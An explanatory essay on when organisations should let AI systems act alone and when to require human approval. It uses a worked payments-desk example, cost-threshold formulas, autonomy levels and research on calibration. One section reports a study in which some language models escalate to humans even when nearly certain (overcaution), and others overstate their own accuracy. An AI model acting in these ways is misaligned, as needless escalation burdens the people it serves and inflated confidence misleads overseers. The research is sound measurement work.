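# When organisations should automate AI-supported decisions and when they should add deliberate friction

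## The choice an organisation faces

Organisations use AI systems to issue refunds, screen job applications, sort support requests, deploy software and pay bills. For each of these decisions, the organisation has to choose whether the system acts by itself, waits for a person's approval, or advises a person who decides. Engineers debated this choice long before modern AI, mostly for aircraft, power plants and remotely operated vehicles. Agents have now brought the debate to ordinary offices. These are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent's mistake can send money to the wrong supplier, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer.

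In a hypothetical company, an AI system reads each supplier invoice, matches it to an order and proposes how much to pay, to which account and when. A clerk can check the proposal before the money leaves. Each check costs £4 in clerk's time and delay, which is the review cost, c. The error loss, L, is the expected cost of a wrong decision that takes effect, after any attempt to undo it. For a wrong payment, L is £40 if the bank can recall the money, mostly in fees and staff time, and £4,000 if it cannot. These figures are illustrative.

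Suppose the desk handles 1,000 payments a month, one proposal in a hundred is wrong, and checking everything costs £4,000. If the bank could recall every payment, the ten errors would cost £400 in total, a tenth of the cost of checking. If it could recall none of them, the errors would cost £40,000, and checking would be worthwhile even if clerks stopped only half of them (a catch rate, d, of 0.5), because that would save £20,000. The sensible policy changes between the two cases even though the system and its error rate stay the same.

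### Five ways to divide the work

The desk does not have to pick between a machine that pays everything and a clerk who pays everything. It has at least five options:

- Act. The system sends the payment and records it in a log.
- Act and notify. The system sends the payment and tells a clerk at once, while there is still time to recall it.
- Ask first. The system prepares the payment, and no money leaves until a clerk approves.
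- Advise only. The clerk decides whether to pay and how much. The system supplies evidence, such as a warning that the supplier's bank details changed last week.
- Forbid. The system has no access to this kind of payment, and staff handle it themselves.

Automating a decision means letting the system's decision take effect without a person approving it first. "Act and notify" therefore counts as automation, even though a person is watching. Escalating a case means passing it to a person instead of acting on it.

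"Ask first" and "advise only" can look almost the same on a screen, since in both a clerk sees a recommendation and then clicks something. Under "ask first", the payment is already prepared and the easiest thing for the clerk to do is approve it, whereas under "advise only" the clerk has to reach a decision and enter it, which takes longer but makes it harder to approve something unread.

"Act and notify" only makes sense when the notice arrives in time for someone to act on it. If the bank cannot recall a mistaken £4,000 payment, the clerk learns of the loss too late to prevent it. The desk can address this by waiting an hour before sending any payment that the bank cannot recall, so that the clerk has time to cancel it. The delay may be acceptable for a routine invoice but not when a supplier will not unload the lorry until the money arrives.

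The desk can also mix these options by sorting its payments into tiers, or classes of decisions that share one rule on automation and review. For example, the system could pay small invoices when the payment can be recalled, while a clerk approves every first payment to a new account.

### Where the idea comes from

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, were early to put such options on a scale. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents, Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater equipment. Their scale includes most of the payments desk's options. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level up, it does so unless the human vetoes it within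 a limited time. Higher still, it acts and then informs the human, and at the top it acts and ignores the human.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a method for choosing a level of automation, which a scale alone does not provide. It splits a system's work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. For example, a payments system could read invoices without supervision while a person still releases the money. The paper proposes setting the levels by considering how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences are when its decisions and actions go wrong.

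But they treated those two criteria as secondary. Their primary test was how a given level of automation affects the workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills of the people working alongside it. They reasoned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to pay bills now checks payments that a machine has prepared. That job is duller and prone to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people are asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. The catch rate in the arithmetic above therefore depends partly on how much the desk automates and how often it asks for approval.

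The other source is a business maxim. In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015, its founder, Jeff Bezos, separated two kinds of decision. Type 1 decisions, or "one-way doors", are consequential and irreversible or nearly so, and he wanted people to make them slowly, with much consultation. Type 2 decisions, or "two-way doors", can be reversed, so a capable individual or a small group should make them quickly. He complained that companies, as they grow, apply the heavy Type 1 process to almost everything and become slow, timid and less inventive. The same complaint applies to a payments desk that spends £4,000 a month to prevent £400 of losses.

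In a footnote, Bezos described the opposite mistake, which is habitually using the light process for Type 1 decisions. He wrote that companies that do this go extinct before they get large, and he admitted that this leaves some survivorship bias in his view. The whole passage calls for similar caution, because it reflects one executive's experience of one very successful firm and contains no data on decisions. Bezos also says little about how likely a decision is to be wrong, beyond requiring that the people who make fast decisions have "high judgment". An organisation can perhaps take a human manager's judgment for granted after a few years, but it has to measure an AI system's.

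Dividing decisions into one-way and two-way doors is also too coarse. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, repeated the distinction in Amazon's 2024 letter, but he described a one-way door as quite difficult, if not impossible, to walk back through, and a two-way door as having few, if any, ramifications. Both descriptions allow for degrees. A recalled payment, for example, still costs £40, which adds up to £400,000 over ten thousand recalls.

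### Autonomy as a design decision

Writers on AI agents have adapted the old scale to focus on the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose this level separately from the agent's capability. For example, developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow, simple task.

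They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends in practice on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator has little agency even if it runs all day without supervision. The distinction helps an organisation judge risk, because knowing that an agent runs unsupervised is of little use without knowing what it can affect.

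Their five levels take their names from the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies them to the payments desk.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | At the payments desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the invoice and asks the system to find the matching order |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The clerk takes disputed invoices, the system takes routine ones, and the clerk can edit any draft |
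| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The system plans the weekly payment run and asks which suppliers matter most |
| L4 | Approver | Clears blockages and signs off consequential actions | The system pays, but asks before any payment the bank cannot recall |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The system pays everything |

Feng and colleagues recommend L4 for work with many lower-stakes decisions, which seems to fit the desk well. They reserve L1 for high-stakes, high-expertise work where an inaccurate action has serious consequences. But L4 depends on solving two problems that they leave open: how the agent can reliably identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and how to stop the user from rubber-stamping them. They also observe that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky may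 carry much the same risk as one that needs none. If the clerk approves every request, the approval step adds £4 to the cost of each payment without reducing losses.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions. One is work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The other is a closed environment, such as a simulation. So full automation is defensible when the system is more reliable than the person checking it, or when its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. Beyond that, they describe the levels without recommending when to use each, so an organisation still has to work out which decisions belong at which level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and adds that higher ones require more rigorous governance.

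### What organisations do now

Official guidance has begun to cover some of this. In 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidance for companies that deploy agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the framework, accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, so it has to specify where people should step in. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework calls for human approval at set checkpoints, especially before irreversible actions such as payments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise includes a domain's tolerance for error and the reversibility of actions among the factors to assess before deployment.

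This advice is difficult to apply in the payments example because "payments" is too broad a class. A team that treated every payment as irreversible would also send the recallable ones to a clerk, and checking those would cost ten times as much as the errors it was meant to prevent.

The best figures on current practice come from Anthropic, which sells the models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined individual tool calls, the single actions that agents take through tools, made by agents belonging to the company's customers. It found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

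The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring. Even if it is accurate, it means 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly. Each edit counts as a separate action, so long runs of edits weigh heavily in the total. A finance department's share of irreversible actions could be much higher. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the researchers could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real.

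People were less often involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. They were involved in some form in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may also bring harder tasks. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users were still watching the agent, and interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from "ask first" towards something like "act and notify". That may well be right for code, but these users each chose their level of oversight through their own settings. An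 organisation that doesn't set its own rule will probably end up with whatever its users choose.

### Friction on purpose

Every option that involves a person slows the decision down. Often the delay is just a side effect of the review, but sometimes it is intended. Deliberate friction is a step that an organisation adds to make people think, wait or consult before a decision takes effect. On the payments desk, for example, a clerk might have to phone the supplier, using a number from the company's own records, before approving a payment to a changed bank account.

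This goes against the usual advice to designers, which is to make everything easy. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that things can be made too easy. One of their examples is Amazon's one-click purchase, which is convenient but removes the pause in which a shopper might reconsider. They describe four kinds of useful friction, which help people control an impulse, interrupt autopilot, prompt people to act, or give up some efficiency to allow exploration. A payments desk mostly needs the kind that interrupts autopilot, since a clerk approving the ninetieth invoice of the morning is more likely to be inattentive than impulsive. Chen and Schmidt classify friction and give examples, but do not test whether any kind prevents errors.

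Plenty of friction has no such purpose. If the clerk has to open three programs to see the invoice, the order and the contract, the review takes longer and probably gets worse, because the clerk spends effort finding the evidence instead of weighing it. The desk should fix bad design like this.

Obstruction is a different problem because it serves a purpose other than improving decisions. It wears people down until they give up on a choice that the organisation would rather they did not make. If approving the system's proposal takes one click but rejecting it takes a form and a manager's signature, clerks will soon learn to approve. A supplier is also obstructed if the only way to dispute a rejected invoice is to call a phone line that nobody answers. Motive can be hard to establish from outside, since the rejection form may have started as an honest attempt to collect data on the system's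 mistakes. It is more practical to ask which error the step should prevent and whether it slows people down where that error happens. The call to the supplier passes that test easily. The rejection form fails it because it adds work for clerks who have spotted a problem without slowing down those who have missed one.

### Two questions

To choose among these options for any class of decisions, the organisation first has to estimate how likely an error is. Many systems give each answer or action a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability p that it is right. The desk could set a threshold, τ, and escalate every payment that scores below it. The share of payments it automates is its coverage. τ belongs at the score where the expected loss from acting falls below the cost of asking. For this to work, the scores need calibration, which means that they match outcomes, so about 90%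 of the payments scored 0.9 should be right. They also need resolution, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that scores every payment 0.99 and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the one bad payment in a hundred.

The organisation also has to ask how reversible an error would be, meaning how fully, how cheaply and for how long someone could undo its outcome. The time limit is easy to overlook. A payment to the wrong account may cost £40 if it is caught at ten in the morning, but £4,000 by the afternoon, once the recipient has moved the money on.

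## The threshold rule: when acting costs less than asking

The payments desk can work out where to put τ from costs it has already estimated. Suppose the system proposes a payment that has probability p of being right. If the desk lets it go, there is a 1 − p chance of losing L, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If a clerk checks it first, the desk pays c. Assume for now that the clerk is perfect and stops every wrong payment but no good ones. Asking then costs c and nothing more, so acting is cheaper whenever

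(1 − p)L < c

Dividing by L and rearranging gives p > 1 − c/L, so the threshold is

τ = 1 − c/L

The threshold τ depends only on the ratio of the two costs. On the desk's figures, asking costs £4, so τ is 0.90 for recallable payments (where a mistake costs £40) and 0.999 for unrecallable ones (where it costs £4,000). If the system scores an invoice at 0.97, the expected loss from acting is £1.20 for a recallable payment, so the desk should pay. For an unrecallable payment, the expected loss is £120, so the desk should spend £4 on asking first.

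### From reading machines to credit cards

A system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from rejecting the input, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) summarise the rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. The rule dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn print with noisy devices as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence beforehand, and the best system is the one with the lowest expected risk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the optimal rule for rejecting a character instead of guessing it, and showed how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. Rejecting instead of guessing became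 known as the reject option.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, analysed decisions where different mistakes have different costs. He noted that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction even if it is probably legitimate. In his illustration, approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20, while refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should approve a $100 transaction if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 transaction only if it is at least about 96% likely to be. So a payments desk shouldn't really use one L for all unrecallable payments, since L grows with the invoice.

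L also depends on which way the decision can go wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a system that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews, while a false alarm costs as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" needs 99% confidence to go through unchecked, but a prediction of "too warm" needs only 67%. For the same reason, proposals to pay an invoice probably need a different threshold from proposals to reject one.

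Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. He criticised a public dataset on German loans whose cost table assigned 0 to refusing a bad borrower and 1 to refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The payments desk would make a similar mistake if it charged £4 to every review and also credited £4 of "savings" to every automated payment. Counting the same £4 twice would lower τ for recallable payments from 0.90 to 0.80.

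### When the reviewer misses errors

Clerks are not perfect. If a clerk stops only a share d of the wrong payments, review still leaves an expected loss of (1 − d)(1 − p)L, on top of the £4. Compared with acting, the clerk saves d(1 − p)L, and review is worth its cost only when that exceeds c:

d(1 − p)L > c, so τ = 1 − c/(dL)

With d = 1, this is the earlier formula. If d is instead 0.136, a catch rate that researchers have measured in human reviewers, the threshold for unrecallable payments falls from 0.999 to about 0.993. For recallable payments it falls from 0.90 to about 0.26, so a £4 check is worthwhile only if the payment is at least about 74% likely to be wrong. If d fell below 0.1, checking a recallable payment would never be worth the cost, even when the proposal was certain to be wrong.

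The desk automates more payments under the lower threshold, but the payments are no safer. Among 1,000 unrecallable payments that each score 0.995, about five are wrong. The table compares four ways to handle these 1,000 payments. The phone call to the supplier is a hypothetical check that costs £10 and stops 90% of wrong payments.

| What the desk does | Cost of checks | Expected losses | Total |
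|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without asking | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Uses a clerk who stops 13.6% of errors | £4,000 | £17,280 | £21,280 |
| Phones the supplier | £10,000 | £2,000 | £12,000 |
| Uses a perfect clerk | £4,000 | £0 | £4,000 |

If the desk can only choose between the first two rows, it should pay without asking and lose £20,000, which is the cheaper of two bad options. A payment that scores exactly τ has an expected loss of c/d, which is £4 with a perfect clerk but more than £29 with the weak one. The formula therefore allows larger expected losses when the reviewer is worse. A manager who sees τ fall for this reason should look for another option, such as a better check, a delay that makes the payment recallable, or taking these payments away from the system.

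A failed check also costs as much as a successful one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews in the American food-assistance programme, included this cost and varied how often reviewers corrected real errors flagged by an AI system. When reviewers corrected 60% of these errors instead of 100%, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target fell from 21 to 17 if only flagged cases were reviewed, and from 27 to 24 if ordinary reviews of unflagged cases continued as well.

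### When the reviewer stops good decisions

Both formulas assume that reviewers never reject a good decision. If they do, review has a further cost. Let f be the share of good payments that clerks wrongly stop, and F the cost of each such mistake. Review is then worthwhile only when d(1 − p)L exceeds c + pfF, and the threshold becomes

τ = (dL − c)/(dL + fF)

Suppose clerks stop 2% of good payments and each one costs £100 in late fees and apologies. For a clerk who catches every error, τ falls from 0.90 to 0.86 for recallable payments, and from 0.999 to 0.9985 for unrecallable ones. The effect is larger than a 2% rate suggests because most payments are good. A clerk who checks a whole month's payments catches ten bad ones but also stops about 20 good ones, which costs nearly £2,000.

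Lonkar (2026) accounts for reviewers' mistakes differently in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper about systems that read invoices and bank statements. He uses r, the chance that a reviewed result is still wrong, whoever caused the error. Review is worthwhile when the probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L. If one reviewed payment in 500 still goes out wrong, τ for unrecallable payments is 0.997. This version suits a clerk who re-enters the invoice from scratch, because the clerk's error rate then has little to do with the system's. A catch rate is more natural for a clerk who looks over a finished proposal, because the errors that remain depend on how many there were to begin with.

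Yu and colleagues proved that passing a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases. In their river test, the reviewer had to be more than 93.05% accurate on the cases passed to them. The system alone was right 92.7% of the time overall. Adding a simulated reviewer who was 90% accurate lowered this to 91.3%, while adding one who was 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. With a reviewer who was only 70% accurate, adjusting the escalation rule for the reviewer's accuracy cut the share of days sent for review from 44.0% to 36.8% and the daily cost from 1.99 reviews to 1.56. But overall accuracy was still only 84.2%, well below the system's 92.7%.

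### How language models make the choice

In many agents, a language model chooses between acting and asking a person without using a formula. Each time it runs a tool instead of asking, it in effect applies a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tried to identify these thresholds in *Act or Escalate?*.

They started with two theorems. The first is that, for an agent with perfectly calibrated estimates, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided some cases score close to it. If no payment scores between 0.90 and 0.92, the desk can use either number as its threshold. The second is that an agent that overstates its accuracy by the same amount in every case acts as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and that expected cost rises as this constant bias grows in either direction.

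The second theorem matters most where errors are expensive. Suppose a check costs £4 and the payments system overstates every probability by 0.05. For recallable payments, the effective threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and the worst payment the system lets through has an expected loss of £6. For unrecallable payments, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.949, and the worst payment has an expected loss of £204.

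DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: two Qwen3.5 models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two Llamas, and two Mistral models. The models made four kinds of yes-or-no prediction based on records of real human decisions: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models that took part in it escalated 68–100% of the time, and the researchers reported these results separately because such dilemmas are not typical work for an agent.

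Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule was on cases of that type, then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and had to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to plot how often each model escalated at each level and estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. They called this accuracy the implicit threshold.

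The threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more often than not even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. Qwen's smaller model was at 56% and its larger one at 81%, while GPT-5-nano was at 91%, far above the larger GPT-5-mini. None of these values is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not mention costs. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would go from a very cautious agent to a very bold one without anyone deciding to change the policy.

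The researchers then removed the signal and used how often each model escalated to infer the accuracy it was assuming for itself. This indirect measure relies on the model treating its own estimate just as it treats a stated one. The implied accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 pairs of a model and a type of case (66%). Averages hid some of the errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but on individual types of case it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

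They also tested two remedies. The first stated in the prompt that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. The second let the model reason longer before answering. The table shows how often the model then took the lower-cost action.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
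| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of asking. The trained model was almost always right at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and it scored 100% on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

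But when they removed the signal again, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it started from a made-up probability, usually 75–85%. At most cost ratios this did no harm because the right action was obvious anyway. At a ratio of 4, where the exact probability mattered, accuracy was between 48% and 68%, roughly chance level.

The near-perfect result is therefore less useful than it looks. An organisation that knows p can do the comparison in one line of ordinary software, without training a model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a related test in which a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI-written drafts. The prompt gave the costs of a check and of a missed error, which made checking a whole draft worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. Given the true error rate, the model switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost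 everything near that threshold. The hard part is getting a trustworthy p. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. It shows that the excess cost of an agent's escalation policy depends on how far off its estimates of success are, so better estimates help more than a cleverer rule.

### Learning to defer

So far d has been the same for all payments. In practice a clerk might spot nearly every duplicate invoice but miss most forged bank details. Take two unrecallable payments that both score 0.995, so that each has an expected loss of £20. If the main risk in the first is duplication, and the clerk catches 90% of duplicates, a £4 check saves an expected £18. If the main risk in the second is forgery, and the clerk catches 10% of forgeries, the same check saves an expected £2, which is less than it costs. The desk should escalate the first payment to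 the clerk and use another safeguard for the second.

In the general approach, called learning to defer, the system estimates both its own chance of being right and the person's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, if the aim is to make the fewest mistakes, the system should hand over a case whenever the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. Chow's rule is the special case in which handing over carries a fixed penalty, whoever receives the case. The paper also allows for an expert who has information the system lacks, such as a clerk who spoke to the supplier that morning.

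Developers can sometimes get better results by training the model and the hand-over rule together than by training the model first, estimating its confidence and the expert's separately, and picking the higher. Mozannar and Sontag explain why. Suppose there are two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger, harder one. A simple model trained on all the cases may fit both groups badly. If developers train it together with the hand-over rule, they can leave the harder group to the expert and fit the model to the other. So the best system to pair with a good clerk may not be the one that is most accurate alone.

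People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent right and wrong answers and sends that expert fewer cases when the record worsens. It beat standard learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in these tests were simulated.

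The rule is hard to apply in practice because an organisation needs data on how its reviewers perform on each type of case. It sees their answers only on the cases it sends them, and learns whether those answers were right only if someone checks later. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem in a setting where feedback arrives late and experts have a backlog.

More elaborate methods are not always better than a simple threshold. In a Columbia River study, Yu and colleagues compared Chow's simple confidence rule with two adapted versions of learning to defer. Chow's rule cost the equivalent of 0.42 reviews a day, compared with 1.05 and 1.31 for the deferral methods. A perfect reviewer who checked every day would have cost 1. The comparison slightly disadvantages the deferral methods, because the researchers attached them to a finished model instead of training the two together.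 Even so, a payments desk should probably start with a single threshold and set separate ones for each type of error only once it has records of which errors its clerks catch.

### If nobody can price an error

A manager might accept all of this and still object that nobody knows what a wrong decision costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list known, fixed costs among the limitations of their own model. But the desk doesn't need an exact price. It needs to know which side of a line the price falls on. The break-even error loss is

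L = c/(d(1 − p))

For the average payment, with p at 0.99 and a perfect clerk, the break-even loss is £400. The desk's estimates were £40 and £4,000, so either could be wrong by a factor of nearly ten without changing the decision. With d at 0.136, the break-even rises to about £2,900, which is much closer to the £4,000 estimate. If the true loss were £2,500, the desk would be checking payments that it should let through, but each £4 check would still save £3.40, so the mistake would cost only 60p per payment. Errors in L are expensive only when they are large and put the estimate on the wrong side of the break-even.

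The table gives the threshold τ for a range of losses and catch rates, with c still at £4.

| Error loss (L) | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| £400 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| £4,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| £40,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |

A manager who knows only that an error costs between £400 and £4,000 can still narrow the threshold, for a reasonably good clerk, to between 0.98 and 0.999. The manager can then count how many payments score in that range. If there are 12 a month, the desk can check them all for £48 without a more precise estimate of L. If there are 600, it is worth finding out more about L.

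Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation for the river, counting a missed warm day as equivalent to anywhere from one review to 500. When a missed day counted as five reviews, their escalation policy produced a slightly higher total loss than leaving everything to the system. At ten reviews the total loss was 19% lower, and at 100 it was 78% lower. Anyone who agreed that a missed day was at least ten times as bad as a review could therefore have chosen the escalation policy without a more exact ratio. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) plots the avoidable loss from competing methods at every ratio of review burden to harm, so readers can see whether the best method changes within the plausible range.

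An organisation can also set a threshold without putting a cost on each rejection, meaning each case the model declines to decide. It can instead fix a maximum error rate and automate as much as possible within it, or fix the share to automate and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected loss. In 1957, Chow had already considered minimising errors for a given rejection rate.

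An organisation that sets no figure for the cost of an error usually implies one by how many decisions it checks. Suppose the clerks have time for 200 checks a month, so the desk sends them the 200 lowest-scoring payments, and the highest score among these is 0.97. If the clerks catch every error, the desk is acting as if a wrong payment cost £133. That is too cautious for payments that can be recalled. For those that can't, it is about a thirtieth of the real loss, and the desk needs more clerks.

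The objection does hold for losses so large that averages are misleading. The formula treats one loss of £4 million as equal to a thousand losses of £4,000, which is wrong if the single loss would bankrupt the company. Lonkar proposes a separate limit on critical errors, such as a wrong amount or account number, and would bar the system from acting alone until it has shown that it meets that limit, however good its overall score. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, an organisation needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error, and more if many of them come from the same supplier's template. At 1,000 payments a month, the desk would need at least three months of perfect results.

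## Whether a confidence score can be trusted

The payments desk can calculate c from its wage bill and L from its bank's terms. It has to get p from the AI system or from a second program that examines the system's output. Either may produce a number that looks like a probability but doesn't match observed frequencies.

### Where scores come from

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives each token a probability. None of these is the probability that the whole answer is right. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several ways of producing a score for the whole answer.

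The confidence score that takes the least computation is an average of the token probabilities, but its reliability depends on which tokens are included. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over only the answer itself, a right answer outscored a wrong one about 80% of the time. Researchers call this measure the AUROC, and 0.5 is chance. When they averaged over everything the model wrote, including field names and an explanatory sentence, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a low score can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the answer.

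Developers can also ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, including those whose makers keep token probabilities private. But Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on human feedback can make its stated confidence less reliable and more inflated. As a third option, developers can give the question and answer to a judge, which is either a second model or the same model in a fresh session, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. A judge that could not have answered the question may also be poor at grading the answer.

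Agreement among repeated samples is another signal. The desk could run the same invoice through the system ten times and score it 0.8 if eight runs produced the same account number. That multiplies the computing bill by ten, and someone has to define what counts as the same output. This is easy for account numbers and harder for letters, because the same message can be worded in many ways. Lin and colleagues think it is harder still for actions, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. A wrong answer can also score highly if a confusing invoice template causes the same error in every run.

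The last approach trains a separate scorer on past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. One such scorer, called a probe, is a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it has computed by the end of its answer. Companies that rent a closed model can't see these numbers, but they can train a classifier on the model's input and output text. Alves and Vermeersch call this classifier a metamodel.

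### Why calibration is not enough

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, finds the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more cases more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in bin) × |mean score − accuracy|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. When each bin holds a single score value, it splits exactly into three parts:

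Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it stays the same however the same answers are scored.

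Suppose the desk has 1,000 payments that can't be recalled, ten of them wrong, and three scoring systems. Flat gives every payment a score of 0.99, the base rate of right payments. Sorted gives 1.00 to 900 payments, all of them right, and 0.90 to the other 100, of which 90 are right. Skewed divides the payments into the same two groups but gives the first 0.80 and the second 0.30.

| System | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Sent to a clerk at τ = 0.999 |
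|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1,000 |
| Sorted | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 100 |
| Skewed | 0.24 | 0.0720 | 0.0009 | 0.0099 | 0.0810 | 1,000 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every payment the same score, so whatever the threshold, the desk checks either all of them for £4,000 or none. With Sorted, the desk checks 100 payments for £400 and loses nothing if the clerk makes no mistakes.

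Skewed has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet it is far more useful than Flat. If the desk looks up how often payments scored 0.80 turned out right, it can relabel them 1.00 and the others 0.90, which turns Skewed into Sorted. This recalibration cannot do the same for Flat, because relabelling never changes how the payments are ranked.

The Brier score is a poor guide here too. Sorted cuts the cost of checks by 90%, but its Brier score is only 9% better than Flat's, because the uncertainty term dominates the score when errors are rare. Lin and colleagues add that ECE depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and that these choices can change which method scores best. Buyers comparing products would do better to ask each vendor how many cases its system can automate at a given accuracy.

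### An experiment in gated automation

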